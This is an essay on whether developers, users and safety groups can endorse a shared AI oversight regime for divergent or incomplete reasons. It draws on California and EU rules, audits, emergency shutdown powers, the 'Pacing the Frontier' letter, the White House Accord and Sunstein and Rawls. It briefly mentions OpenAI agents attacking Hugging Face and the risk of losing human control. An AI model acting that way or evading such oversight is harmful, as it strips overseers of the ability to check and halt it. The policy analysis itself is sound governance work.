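# Can stakeholders endorse a shared AI oversight regime for reasons they do not fully understand?

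## What does it mean to endorse a regime for reasons one does not fully understand?

An AI oversight regime is a set of rules and bodies that check how developers build AI systems and how people use them, with some power to require changes or stop a system. Developers, users and public bodies can support such a regime even if they can't fully explain why it should work and don't agree on what it is for. Since the seventeenth century, political philosophers have asked what the consent of the governed contributes to a government's right to rule. The same question applies to the bodies that now oversee AI, but it is harder to answer because the subject is technical and much of the evidence is secret.

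### What a regime contains

An AI oversight regime usually includes standards, tests, audits, incident reports and a power to stop a release. California is a useful example because its laws already contain some of these and its government has proposed the rest.

Standards set out what a developer must do. A California law in force since January 2026 requires large developers of frontier AI (general-purpose models at or near the most capable) to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents (Tam, *United States*, a lawyer's survey of the American rules). *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes the bargain behind that law. Because the companies hold much of the technical expertise, the state trusts them to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, while public bodies get the means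 to check their claims. In November 2026 the state government recommended a stricter arrangement in which the state would set the baseline itself (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

Tests examine what a model can do and how it behaves. The European Union's AI Act requires them for the most capable general-purpose models (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 55*). An audit goes further: *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines it as work by a third party who verifies a developer's safety and security claims and evaluates its systems and practices against standards, with deep access to the developer's unpublished information. The auditor might study training processes, read governance records or interview staff. California's SB 813, which became law in September 2026 (CalMatters,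 *SB 813*, 2026), creates a framework for such outside bodies, and the state has until January 2028 to certify them (The Next Web, *California is deciding who may verify AI*, 2026).

Authorities learn from incident reports that something has gone wrong. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical incident, and the November recommendations would cut that to 48 hours, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

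An oversight regime may also include the power to stop a model. Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission may request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. California's officials have no comparable emergency power yet, but recommendations described in UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* would let them order a halt on compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing human control. The order would take effect at once, the developer could challenge it in court, and officials would have to lift it when the danger had passed. Without such a power, the rest of the regime may achieve little. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington advocacy group, says in Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior*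 (2026) that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools".

### Who the parties are

Developers know the most about a model, including how they trained it, what it did in their own tests and what worried their staff. An audit puts their trade secrets at some risk, and a halted release loses them money and market position. Brundage and colleagues see a structural conflict of interest, because the company that judges whether a model is too dangerous to release is also racing to release it, and its safety team can come under pressure to narrow the checks or sign off early. Developers also have reasons to want oversight. A company that pays for safety work loses ground to one that only claims to have done it, unless an outsider can tell the two apart.

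Users, from individuals to hospitals and banks, live with the results but can inspect very little. The same is true of investors and insurers with money at stake in the models. A bad model can hurt any of these groups, and an overcautious regime can keep a good one from them.

Overseers are the public agencies and the auditors, and what they know depends on the access they get. Agencies face what Ziosi and colleagues call an evidence dilemma, because writing rules early may entrench a bad policy, while waiting leaves society exposed. Private auditors have to think about getting future work. CalMatters reports that Rif Saurous, who works at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, told a California Senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories. Auditors can also depend on laboratories for resources. When METR investigated an attack by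 OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, it used about $400,000 worth of model access, which The Next Web reports OpenAI supplied free.

Safety groups (organisations that research or campaign on the dangers of AI) get most of their information from what developers and overseers choose to publish, and the wider public knows even less. A safety group that supports a regime lends its reputation to it, and loses some of that reputation if the checks turn out to be for show.

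### Endorsement, compliance, acquiescence, consent

Endorsing a regime means accepting it as justified. This depends on what a party thinks, and conduct is poor evidence of that.

Compliance is doing what the rules require, for whatever reason. A provider that denies EU officials access to its model risks a fine, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains. A provider that grants access to avoid the fine has complied, though it may still think the EU AI Act is a mistake. Acquiescence requires even less, only that a party not resist. Enough acquiescence can make a body an effective authority, meaning that people follow its commands even if it has no right to give them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) traces the distinction between effective and legitimate authority through the literature.

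Consent is an act, such as signing a contract, by which a party takes on an obligation. John Locke based political authority on consent and allowed that it could be tacit, and some later writers hold that living in a country counts as consent. One can consent without endorsing. A developer might sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Tam lists among the current administration's voluntary safeguards, because its rivals have signed and a refusal would look bad. One can also endorse without consenting, as a citizen does when she thinks the food-safety laws are fully justified but was never asked to agree to them.

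### Four ways for the reasons to fall short

A party can endorse a regime quite sincerely on poor grounds. The grounds can be incomplete, divergent, mistaken or deferred.

A party's reasons are incomplete when it cannot say why the rule works. A driver who has skidded on summer tyres in January supports a law that requires winter tyres. He has felt the difference on the road but does not know that cold stiffens the rubber. Much support for testing AI models before release is like this. Brundage and colleagues point out that government institutes in Britain and the United States found safety problems in models before release, which the developers then addressed. Someone who backs testing because of that record has a decent reason, but the record alone does not explain why the tests caught those faults or which faults they would miss. Specialists share some of this ignorance. The Center for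 Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) describes how hard it remains to build evaluations that reliably measure what the assessor intends.

Reasons are divergent when they differ between parties, so the problem cannot arise with a single supporter. Two neighbours petition to keep lorries off their street at night, one because she cycles home from a late shift and the other because he wants to sleep. Both reasons are sound, and both neighbours fully understand them. With AI audits, an insurer wants data for pricing a policy, and a safety group wants to prevent a catastrophe. Brundage and colleagues count both safer systems and more confident investment among the motives for auditing, and they concede that the two sometimes call for different designs. Divergence becomes a problem when the supporters have to decide what the auditor should look at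 first. John Rawls's overlapping consensus and Cass Sunstein's incompletely theorized agreement are two accounts of how people settle on rules despite such differences.

A person endorses a regime for mistaken reasons when a belief behind the support is false. A tenant might back a ban on charging electric bicycles in the hallway because he thinks the residents share the cost of the electricity, when in fact the landlord pays for it. The ban may still be good, since the batteries can catch fire. A Californian might back her state's AI rules because she believes that officials can already switch off a dangerous model in an emergency. In November 2026 they could not, and UA.News notes that the proposed power needs the legislature's approval. She could still have an excellent explanation, worked out entirely on her own, of why such a power would help.

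Deferred reasons rest on someone else's judgement. A shopper might support the recall of a batch of cheese because a food inspector has found listeria in it. She can explain why shops should not sell contaminated cheese, but she relies on the inspector to know that this batch is contaminated. Similarly, a hospital might buy an AI model because an auditor has passed it. Its managers know how false medical information could harm a patient, but the evidence about this particular model is largely confidential and takes an expert to interpret, so even diligent managers have to rely on someone else's assessment.

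The examples also show that each shortfall can occur without the others. The driver takes nobody's word for anything, the shopper can explain the rule, the neighbours have their facts right, and the tenant has a complete but false explanation. Actual supporters probably combine several of these shortfalls, and the usual evidence does not separate them. Wiblin reports in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that four in five Americans want the government to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development. A poll of that kind counts supporters but doesn't measure how many of them could explain a single rule, or how many have adopted the view of a person they trust.

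### Legitimacy and the belief in it

Legitimacy is a regime's right to make and enforce its rules. Most philosophical writing on it concerns states, but the Encyclopedia of the Philosophy of Law and Social Philosophy's *Legitimacy* applies the standard to any governing body, including international agencies and municipalities. Perceived legitimacy is the belief among those subject to a regime that it has that right. The sociologist Max Weber used "legitimacy" for the belief alone. He thought this belief worth studying because an order that people believe in is more stable than one they follow from self-interest or habit.

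People can be wrong about whether a regime has the right to govern. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, reports a study by Fu, Xu and Zhang of respondents in China. Orderly legal form raised perceived legitimacy even for the censorship of online speech, and even without rights guarantees or independent courts behind it, though signs of fair treatment raised it more. The finding is about what respondents believed, not whether the censors had any right to censor. Good results don't guarantee that people will see a regime as legitimate either. Abiri gives the example of social media companies, which made it far easier to speak and organise, but the public still wanted to know why a handful of firms should set the rules.

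The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several views of what gives an authority the right to rule. John Simmons requires the actual consent of the governed. Rawls asks whether all citizens, as reasonable people, can endorse the constitution's essentials for reasons they share. This is a form of public reason, the requirement that rules be justifiable to everyone they bind. Joseph Raz holds that an authority is legitimate if people act better on the reasons they already have by following its directives than by working things out for themselves.

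How much poor reasons undermine legitimacy depends on which of these views is right. The Californian who thinks the state can already shut down a model is mistaken. If legitimacy requires her consent, her error may mean that she never consented to the actual regime. On Raz's view, the error hardly matters if the regime serves her. Rawls would ask what she could reasonably endorse and give less weight to the reasons she happens to have. His publicity condition also requires that people be able to know the rules and the real justification for them.

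### An auditor, a developer and a safety group

Suppose a law creates an independent auditor. Before each release, the auditor must be given access to the new model and the developer's internal test results. The auditor checks the model against published standards and can halt the release until the developer has dealt with any problems. A public body pays the auditor and assigns the work, so the developer cannot choose a lenient auditor. This auditor has more power than the verification organisations in California's recommendations, which would report their findings to state regulators and let them decide whether to halt a release.

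The developer supports the law because it expects to pass the audit. It believes that its models are safe, that the auditor will halt careless rivals' models, and that a clean audit will win over hesitant customers. The safety group supports the same law because it expects the auditor to stop dangerous models, including this developer's. They cannot both be right about the developer's models. Neither could explain in any detail how the auditor's tests work, and the users who will rely on the results know even less.

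This law raises three separate questions. The first is whether the support of the developer and the safety group helps justify the auditor's power, or whether that power would be just as rightful or wrongful without it. The second is whether their support lasts after the auditor has halted a model, or let several in a row through, and one side sees that it guessed wrong. The third is how to get support from two parties who want the auditor for such different purposes. Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. The developer and the safety group might agree on a text quickly and fall out over the first halt, and an auditor whose powers would be justified might never get enough support to be created.

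## What do the parties to AI oversight now agree on, and do they mean the same thing?

Between July and September 2026, competitors took common positions on AI three times. Employees of rival companies signed an open letter about slowing AI development, six companies signed an accord at the White House, and the United States and China announced a dialogue. None of these is an oversight regime yet, because none gives an outside body the power to stop a system. But the parties put some of what they agreed in writing, and several explained why they supported it, though we can mostly only guess at their private motives.

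### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July employees of frontier AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that the leading companies believe they are close to automating AI research, that capabilities might then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems, and that competition discourages any single company or country from slowing down. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). As The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out, they wanted the means to slow down if that became necessary and did not call for a pause.

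akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, a copy of the signatory list posted on the code-sharing site GitHub, counted 1,134 names on the first day, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. The blogger Simon Willison later gave the total as 1,324. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed the letter as companies. OpenAI's statement, which the newsletter thezvi reprinted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, places the need to pace AI "at some point in the future".

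The seventy signatories who left public comments disagree about a good deal. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote, "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race." His colleague David Clyde is afraid of every path he can see that lacks a negotiated slowdown in the near future. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic does not think the current pace is dangerous yet, but wants the option to slow down in case it becomes so. Danny Sawyer of Google expects any attempt at pacing to be extremely difficult and possibly harmful. He signed because he would rather have a researched plan than one that governments improvise in a crisis.

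The signatories also differ on who should have the power to slow AI development. Francesca Surraco of Anthropic wants binding regulation now because she thinks the risks are too serious to leave to voluntary commitments alone. John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, would like the laboratories to start designing mechanisms before the government gets involved. (The Decoder presents this as a preference for voluntary mechanisms, but Schulman's own wording is milder, and he could well accept a law later.) Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI calls his support "a bit of a conflicted endorsement" because he distrusts what any government might do with technology this powerful. The signatories disagree about China too. Dylan Moore of OpenAI wants the United States to keep its lead and not slow down while competitors advance, whereas Michael Thiessen of Google sees China's stated interest in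 cooperation as a reason to work with it.

Some of these people could accept the same policy. An agreement that slowed American and Chinese companies together, with good verification, might suit both Moore and Thiessen. A policy that suits both Grace Atwood of Anthropic and Micah Carroll of OpenAI is harder to find. Atwood thinks companies should slow down by moving more of their effort into safety research, and she writes that this does not mean reducing the pace of research and development. Carroll thinks governments may urgently want a coordinated slowdown or "an indefinite ban on AI development". Both signed a request for tools to pace the frontier, but under Atwood's definition a company could arguably pace the frontier while training new models as fast as before.

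This matters because Schulman signed to help establish common knowledge, which means that everyone knows something and knows that the others know it. Jeff Klingner of Google hopes that people in the laboratories, in China and in the United States will be able to coordinate once they see that all the others also want to slow down. They can't learn this from the list of names, because it includes people like Hadfield who don't yet see a need to slow down. The list does establish that more than a thousand insiders want the option of slowing down, which is closer to what Schulman had in mind.

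The comments come from about 6% of the first day's signatories, nearly all of whom wrote under their own names, with their employers listed beside them. The other 1,064 gave no public reason. Motives are even harder to determine. Fortune calls the letter's language "slightly vague" and suggests that the drafters were perhaps allowing for the regulatory climate, since export controls had led to the suspension of two Anthropic models for several weeks and officials' concerns had delayed an OpenAI release. This is a reasonable guess, but Fortune presents it only as a guess. A leading company might also welcome a slowdown that kept its rivals from catching up, but neither the statement nor the comments provide any evidence of that motive.

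The laboratories' leaders kept talking about a slowdown after the letter came out. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had discussed the "need" for a slowdown. By September Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist and a signatory, had gone further than the letter, writing that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). The government they had petitioned was less keen. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, published after a November summit in China, reported that President Trump rejected "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology and anything else that would control or stifle it.

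### The White House Accord

On 29 September, Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. This agreement is more concrete, but it concerns a different problem. The signatories promised to check their systems, and the parts of the text that IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* reproduces do not mention pace.

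Each company agrees to monitor the capabilities and alignment of its models during training and deployment, with controls covering cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that hack into other systems. An internal team checks that these controls work, and the company brings in an independent external auditor or evaluator to assess them. An independent board committee receives the reports and makes sure the problems get fixed. The companies will also meet regularly to develop standards. These commitments are voluntary, though the signatories say it may make sense to turn them into law "over time".

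According to the text, the purpose of the four layers is to assure each company, its customers and the public that the technology is "operating as intended". Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, gave much the same reason at the White House, where he stressed the need for public confidence. Trump spoke that day about competition with China and said, "Whoever wins super intelligence wins." He was talking about the technology in general, so the remark is weak evidence of why he wants audits. The two aims are compatible, since a president who wants American companies to win can also want customers to trust their products.

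The words "as intended" leave open whose intentions count. Suppose one company wants its model to refuse every request to find weaknesses in software, while another wants its model to help any customer who claims to be a security researcher. An auditor could find that each model does what its developer intended and pass them both. A customer who read only the audit results would not know that the second company had accepted much more risk. Shared standards could prevent this, but the companies agreed to the audits before they had written any. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the text does not create a common auditor or specify a testing method.

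"Independent" can also be read in several ways. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls the Accord's handling of independent assessments a giant loophole and asks who will audit the auditors. She runs a company that sells AI assurance, so she has a commercial interest in strict rules about who may do this work, but her question is still a good one. A company could take "independent" to mean only that the auditor works for a separate firm, while a safety group might insist that the company neither choose nor pay the auditor.

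By December the companies had set some deadlines. Their representatives met administration officials on 3 December, with SpaceX attending in place of xAI. According to the White House summary in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December. They also committed to minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, and each company "will aim" to have its board committee meet by the same date to review compliance. These are real steps for a voluntary agreement that was about nine weeks old. But the promised standards are internal, and the companies could meet every deadline without agreeing on what a safe model is.

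### The dialogue between Washington and Beijing

The American and Chinese governments described their agreement in separate statements that give it different names. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on the term. China's statement of 26 September calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", as Reuters reported that month. Beijing said it valued Washington's use of the new term, which is not the same as adopting it.

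The dialogue's name may not matter much. Many researchers use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system far more capable than people, which would exclude most of today's AI from the dialogue. But on the day he signed the Accord, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official usage, so his government may use the two terms to mean the same thing. The order also gave officials 60 days to propose a definition, so the US government had not settled what the term meant when it named the dialogue.

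In Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent warns that the US and China should have no illusions about their differences on AI. He wants to use their talks to prevent misunderstandings, share good practice in testing advanced models, and set up a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) also quotes him as wanting to keep "human judgment firmly in command of this technology".

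Chinese accounts were more general. A few days before the September summit, China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), a report from the state news agency Xinhua, described "candid, in-depth and constructive" exchanges during wider trade consultations. After the summit, Beijing called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). Bessent talks mainly about risk, while the Chinese phrase is about progress, but we can't infer Chinese motives from diplomatic phrases like these. Beijing can want warning of an accident and also want its AI industry to grow, as Washington plainly does.

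After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made using AI. VOA, a broadcaster funded by the US government, reports that no written statement from the talks included this. The public therefore has only one party's oral summary of the agreement, and "involved" could mean as little as an officer having ten seconds to approve a target that a machine has picked. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions stay in human hands, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations.

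### "Human control" in two online communities

Almost everyone in these debates favours human control. In *Human Control Is the Anchor, Not the Answer*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) tried to measure whether people who talk about it mean the same thing. They compared two Reddit communities that formed around AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with some autonomy). One, r/openclaw, is about OpenClaw, software for running an agent on one's own machine. The other, r/moltbook, is about Moltbook, a social network where agents post and humans mostly watch.

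Shi and DiFranzo gathered posts and comments from r/openclaw and r/moltbook up to 6 February 2026. Both communities had become active on 30 January, so the data cover about a week. They combined each post with its top-level comments into one document and, after filtering, had 698 threads, 350 from r/openclaw and 348 from r/moltbook. They then ran latent Dirichlet allocation, a topic model that treats each thread as a mixture of topics and each topic as a set of words with probabilities, and finds topics that account for which words tend to appear together. Shi and DiFranzo settled on three topics for the combined threads. The model does not name the topics, so a single analyst assigned each one to a theme, using its most prominent words and some typical threads.

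| Theme | r/openclaw | r/moltbook |
|---|---|---|
| Human control and oversight | 54.57% | 20.11% |
| Task delegation and usage | 34.57% | 0.86% |
| Reliability and execution risk | 10.86% | 79.02% |

(The 10.86% is what remains after the two r/openclaw figures that Shi and DiFranzo report.)

To express the gap between the columns as one number, they used the Jensen-Shannon divergence. Write P for the first column, Q for the second and M for their average, theme by theme. The divergence is then

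JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ p log₂(p/m) + ½ Σ q log₂(q/m),

where p, q and m are the shares of each theme. If the columns were identical, every ratio would be 1, every logarithm 0, and the divergence 0. If the communities had no theme in common it would be 1. Here the first sum comes to about 0.410 and the second to 0.426, which average to the 0.418 that Shi and DiFranzo report. One can also read the figure as information. Suppose someone flips a coin to choose a community, draws a theme at random according to that community's shares, and tells you only the theme. On average you would have 0.418 of the one bit you need to work out which community it was.

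The gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Resampling the threads gave a 95% interval of 0.361 to 0.482, and shuffling them between communities gave a p-value of 0.0005. A different method of grouping the texts gave a similar divergence, 0.399. Shi and DiFranzo conclude that both communities appeal to "human control" without sharing a definition of it. On their reading, r/openclaw members want limits on what an agent can do, such as permissions and a way to undo its actions, while r/moltbook members worry about legitimacy, trust and who is responsible for what an agent says.

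That conclusion is plausible, but the numbers do not establish it. Reliability is by far the largest theme in r/moltbook, which fits poorly with a reading centred on legitimacy. The analyst's scheme included a theme for trust and social risk, but none of the three combined topics went into it. A separate model of r/moltbook alone gives the conclusion some support, because "consciousness" is among the leading words of one topic and the paper describes the topics as platform norms and human-likeness. Security and privacy attracted the most upvotes in r/moltbook, followed by human control.

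A further doubt is that none of the three combined topics has "control" or "oversight" among its ten leading words. Only one topic's list includes "human". The same list is the only one with "moltbook", so that topic presumably accounts for the 79% labelled reliability. If so, the topic labelled "human control" is one of the other two, whose leading words are mostly words like "openclaw", "model", "use" and "help". The 54.57% and 20.11% depend heavily on the analyst's judgement about what such a list means. No second analyst checked that judgement, and Shi and DiFranzo say future work should include such a check. The divergence may show little more than that people who discuss two different products use different words. The study also measures only vocabulary, and people can describe control differently while supporting the same rule for the same reason. At most, it raises the question of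 whether the diplomats take "human judgment in command" to mean a person who can halt the system or a person who answers for what it does.

### Which shortfalls can be seen

Divergent reasons are the easiest to document because the letter's signatories wrote theirs down. Some of those reasons are also incomplete. Lauren Deason of Meta wrote that "much more clarity will be needed" on what pacing the frontier means, and that she supports international cooperation to define it. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI doesn't know what form the tools should take. Both say they can't explain how the tools would work, since nobody has designed them. The companies that signed the Accord were in a similar position with audits, because they had yet to write the standards.

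At least one signatory must also support the letter partly because of a false belief, since two of them contradict each other. Luke Bennett of Anthropic wrote that there is "nothing to lose from collectively slowing down", while Dawn Song, a vice president for AI research at Meta, wrote that pacing could do more harm than good if done poorly. It is too early to say who is wrong, and the answer may depend on the eventual design of the tools. The stated reasons for the Accord and the dialogue, such as a company's wish for the public to have confidence, are too general to test in this way.

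Hardly any of the comments appeal to other people's judgement. Stephanie Chan of Google mentions that prominent figures such as Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, have supported the ability to slow down, and Jason Wolfe of OpenAI cites the many experts who think an intelligence explosion (a rapid acceleration as AI improves AI) is plausible within two years. Both work in the field and also give their own arguments. Some of the 1,064 who left no comment may have signed because they trust Amodei or Pachocki, but we can't tell from a list of names. The people who would have to rely most on others' judgement, such as patients or the managers of a hospital that buys an AI model, were not parties to any of the three agreements.

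## Can people agree on rules without agreeing on why they are right?

The employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" want the same tools for reasons that differ and sometimes conflict. Many philosophers and legal scholars would not find this surprising. Citizens have lived under common constitutions for centuries without agreeing on what makes those constitutions right, and they probably still would not have reached agreement if they had insisted on settling that first. On this view, people who want to act together have to agree on what to do, but each party can keep its own reasons for doing it.

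### Sunstein on leaving the theory out

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein set out the idea in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995). One of his examples is religious liberty. Some people support it for the sake of social peace, others because they think the state owes everyone equal respect, and some believers because they think their faith commands it. They can all oppose a law that closes mosques without settling whose reason is right.

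People reach such agreements at several levels of abstraction. They may accept a very general principle, such as freedom of speech, but disagree about whether it protects libel. They may accept a more specific principle, such as that the state must not discriminate by race, but disagree about why discrimination is wrong and whether a university may favour black applicants. Or they may agree only on a result, such as that the police should release a particular protester, and on a narrow rule that explains it.

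AI oversight has the same levels. Almost anyone can accept that developers should act responsibly. Fewer people accept that an outsider should test dangerous models before release, and those who do may disagree about which models are dangerous. People with quite different views about AI could support a ruling on a single case, such as one that keeps a model off the market until it stops giving out recipes for nerve agents. Sunstein (2007) argues in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law* that abstract agreements help people write a constitution, while agreements on particular doctrines and practices help them live under one.

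Sunstein's most distinctive advice is that when people can't resolve a dispute, it often works better to turn to the details. A philosopher would usually look for a more general principle that both sides accept. But people who would never agree about the nature of equality may agree about the case in front of them.

He thinks judges especially should work like this. An appeal court has several judges with different convictions, many cases and little time for each. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin had imagined an ideal judge, Hercules, who has the time and intellect to fit every decision into a complete theory of the law. Real judges can't do that, and a judge whom nobody elected has a weak claim to impose a grand theory. Narrow rulings are also easier on the losing side. If a woman loses on a detail of a statute, the court has not told her that her deepest beliefs are false, and she may win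 next time. If moral opinion changes, a later court can revise a narrow ruling more easily than a whole theory.

Sunstein admits that leaving deeper reasons unstated has drawbacks. People can agree on a wrong result and, if nobody has to defend it in depth, may not notice. Rulings that judges make one at a time may also be inconsistent. To say that a new case is like an old one, a judge needs some idea of which similarities matter, and that idea comes from a theory even if she never states it. So Sunstein treats narrow reasoning as a presumption and accepts that courts sometimes have to consider deeper principles.

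The parties to this kind of agreement don't need to understand much. A hospital manager could support the nerve-agent ruling without having an opinion on how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe, as long as she knew what the model had done and what the ruling required.

### The Universal Declaration and Maritain's remark

The usual historical example is the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The United Nations General Assembly adopted it on 10 December 1948 by 48 votes to none, with eight abstentions (the Soviet bloc, Saudi Arabia and South Africa). The governments that voted for it came from very different religious and political traditions.

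Accounts of the Declaration often quote a remark by the French Catholic philosopher Jacques Maritain. In the common version, which V. Bradley Lewis of the Catholic University of America repeats, someone asked Maritain how such agreement was possible, and he answered that we can settle on a list of rights "provided no one asks us why".

Maritain's own account is different. In *Man and the State* (1951), quoted in the Catholic Herald, he recalls that people with strongly opposed ideologies had agreed on a draft list of rights. They, not Maritain, said, "we agree on these rights providing we are not asked why". He had already told the story in his 1949 introduction to a book of essays from UNESCO, the UN's cultural organisation, where he set it at a meeting of one of UNESCO's national commissions. The remark is therefore a second-hand anecdote about a list that the commission discussed. A separate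 body, the UN Commission on Human Rights under Eleanor Roosevelt, drafted the Declaration.

The distinction matters because Roosevelt's commission rejected UNESCO's work. The anthropologist Mark Goodale describes the episode in *Human Rights Back to the Future* (The UNESCO Courier, 2018). In the spring of 1947 UNESCO sent between 150 and 170 questionnaires on the philosophical basis of human rights to intellectuals, politicians, theologians and institutions, and about sixty replied. A committee of experts reported its conclusions from the replies to Roosevelt's commission in August. Most of the commission's members apparently did not know about the survey. In December they voted 8 to 4, with one abstention, not to pass the report on to member states or use it in the drafting.

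The people who answered UNESCO did not all agree either. The British art historian Herbert Read wrote that rights and freedoms did not seem to him to exist on a universal scale. Morris Ernst, a cofounder of the American Civil Liberties Union, declined to take part because he thought the time for general resolutions about liberty was over. UNESCO's book printed thirty of the replies. Goodale's *Letters to the Contrary* adds 22 more from the archives, along with several refusals that contain arguments of their own. Some later scholars had used the survey as proof that every culture accepts human rights, which Goodale considers implausible. Maritain had little to do with the drafting. Pallares Yabur (2018) calls his role marginal in *Una introducción a la relación entre Jacques Maritain y algunos redactores nucleares*, and even an admirer in Angelus News, who describes him as "a godfather to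 the process", grants that he was not active in it.

The drafting debates are better evidence for Sunstein's view, because the delegates argued about the source of human rights and then chose to leave it out of the text. Johannes Morsink's history, *The Universal Declaration of Human Rights* (1999), recounts that Brazil's delegation wanted the first article to say that human beings are created in the image of God, but withdrew the proposal after other delegates objected. The delegates also removed the words "by nature" from the draft, partly because the Chinese delegate, Peng Chun Chang, thought this would keep theological questions out.

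That choice put off some of the disagreement until governments started to turn the Declaration into binding law. The Declaration lists both freedom of expression and a right to social security. Western states tended to regard the first kind of right as enforceable in court and the second as a policy goal, while the Soviet bloc gave social and economic rights much more weight. In 1952 the General Assembly decided to write separate treaties for the two kinds of rights, and it adopted both in 1966. The United States ratified the treaty on civil and political rights in 1992 but has never ratified the other.

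### Rawls and the way out of a truce

John Rawls asks for more than Sunstein does. He wants each party to accept the principles they live under together as morally right, for reasons drawn from its own outlook, and he thinks an agreement without this will not last.

Rawls's main example is religious toleration in sixteenth-century Europe. Catholics and Protestants both believed that a ruler should uphold the true faith and suppress heresy. Where neither side could win, they tolerated each other, but either would have stopped if it had become dominant. Rawls calls this a modus vivendi and compares it to a treaty between two states, each ready to pursue its own aims at the other's expense if conditions change. In an overlapping consensus, a Catholic accepts toleration because she has come to believe that faith must be free, and a Protestant or an atheist accepts it for some moral reason of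 his own. A party that would keep the agreement even if it became much stronger has more than a modus vivendi.

Suppose the developer in the earlier example, which wanted an independent auditor partly to win over hesitant customers, gets so far ahead of its rivals that customers will buy from it whatever the auditor finds. A developer that supported the audit only for commercial reasons would start lobbying against it. One that also thought people have a right to an outside check on machines that could hurt them would put up with the audit even though it no longer helped sales.

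In *Political Liberalism* (1993), Rawls conjectures how a modus vivendi could become an overlapping consensus. In the first stage, people accept liberal principles reluctantly, to secure peace. Few have worked out how all their moral and religious beliefs fit together, so they can come to value the principles for their benefits without asking whether their religion or philosophy supports them. If they later notice a conflict, many will adjust their doctrine and keep the principles. Institutions can help by taking the most divisive questions off the political agenda, relying on kinds of argument that ordinary people can check, and rewarding compromise. This stage results in what Rawls calls a constitutional consensus. People now accept certain political rights and democratic procedures as a matter of principle, but they agree on little else and share no deeper idea of justice.

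In the second stage, political life leads the groups to agree on more. A group that wants a new law has to persuade people outside its own church or movement, so it looks for arguments they could accept. Judges who settle new constitutional disputes need some view of what the rights are for. The consensus also has to extend to matters the first agreement left out, such as whether everyone has enough to live on. In time, most groups come to hold one of a fairly narrow range of ideas about justice, each group for its own moral reasons.

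In the first stage, it helps that people don't fully understand their own views. A believer who had worked out every implication of her doctrine at the start might have rejected toleration before she had lived with it. But the process depends on the arrangement treating people decently in the meantime, and in Europe it took generations. (John Thrasher and Kevin Vallier have since used a model to study how stable the result would be.) The companies that signed the White House Accord have had a few months. They may well believe in outside audits on principle, but we can infer hardly anything about that from their conduct, because so far they have had to give up little to keep their promises.

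### The same reason for everyone, or a reason for each

Philosophers who accept public reason disagree about what it means to justify a rule to everyone. One school, which includes Rawls and Jonathan Quong, requires reasons that everyone can share. On this view, a bishop who opposes slavery because of what he reads in the Bible and wants the law to ban it also owes other citizens a reason they can accept as a reason, such as the equal freedom of persons. The other school requires only that each person have a sufficient reason of their own. This is called the convergence view, because different lines of reasoning converge on one rule. Gerald Gaus defended it in *The Order of Public Reason* (2011) and Kevin Vallier in *Liberal Politics and Public Faith* (2014). For Vallier, other people must be able to see that the bishop's reason counts as a reason for him by his own standards, but they don't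 have to give it any weight themselves.

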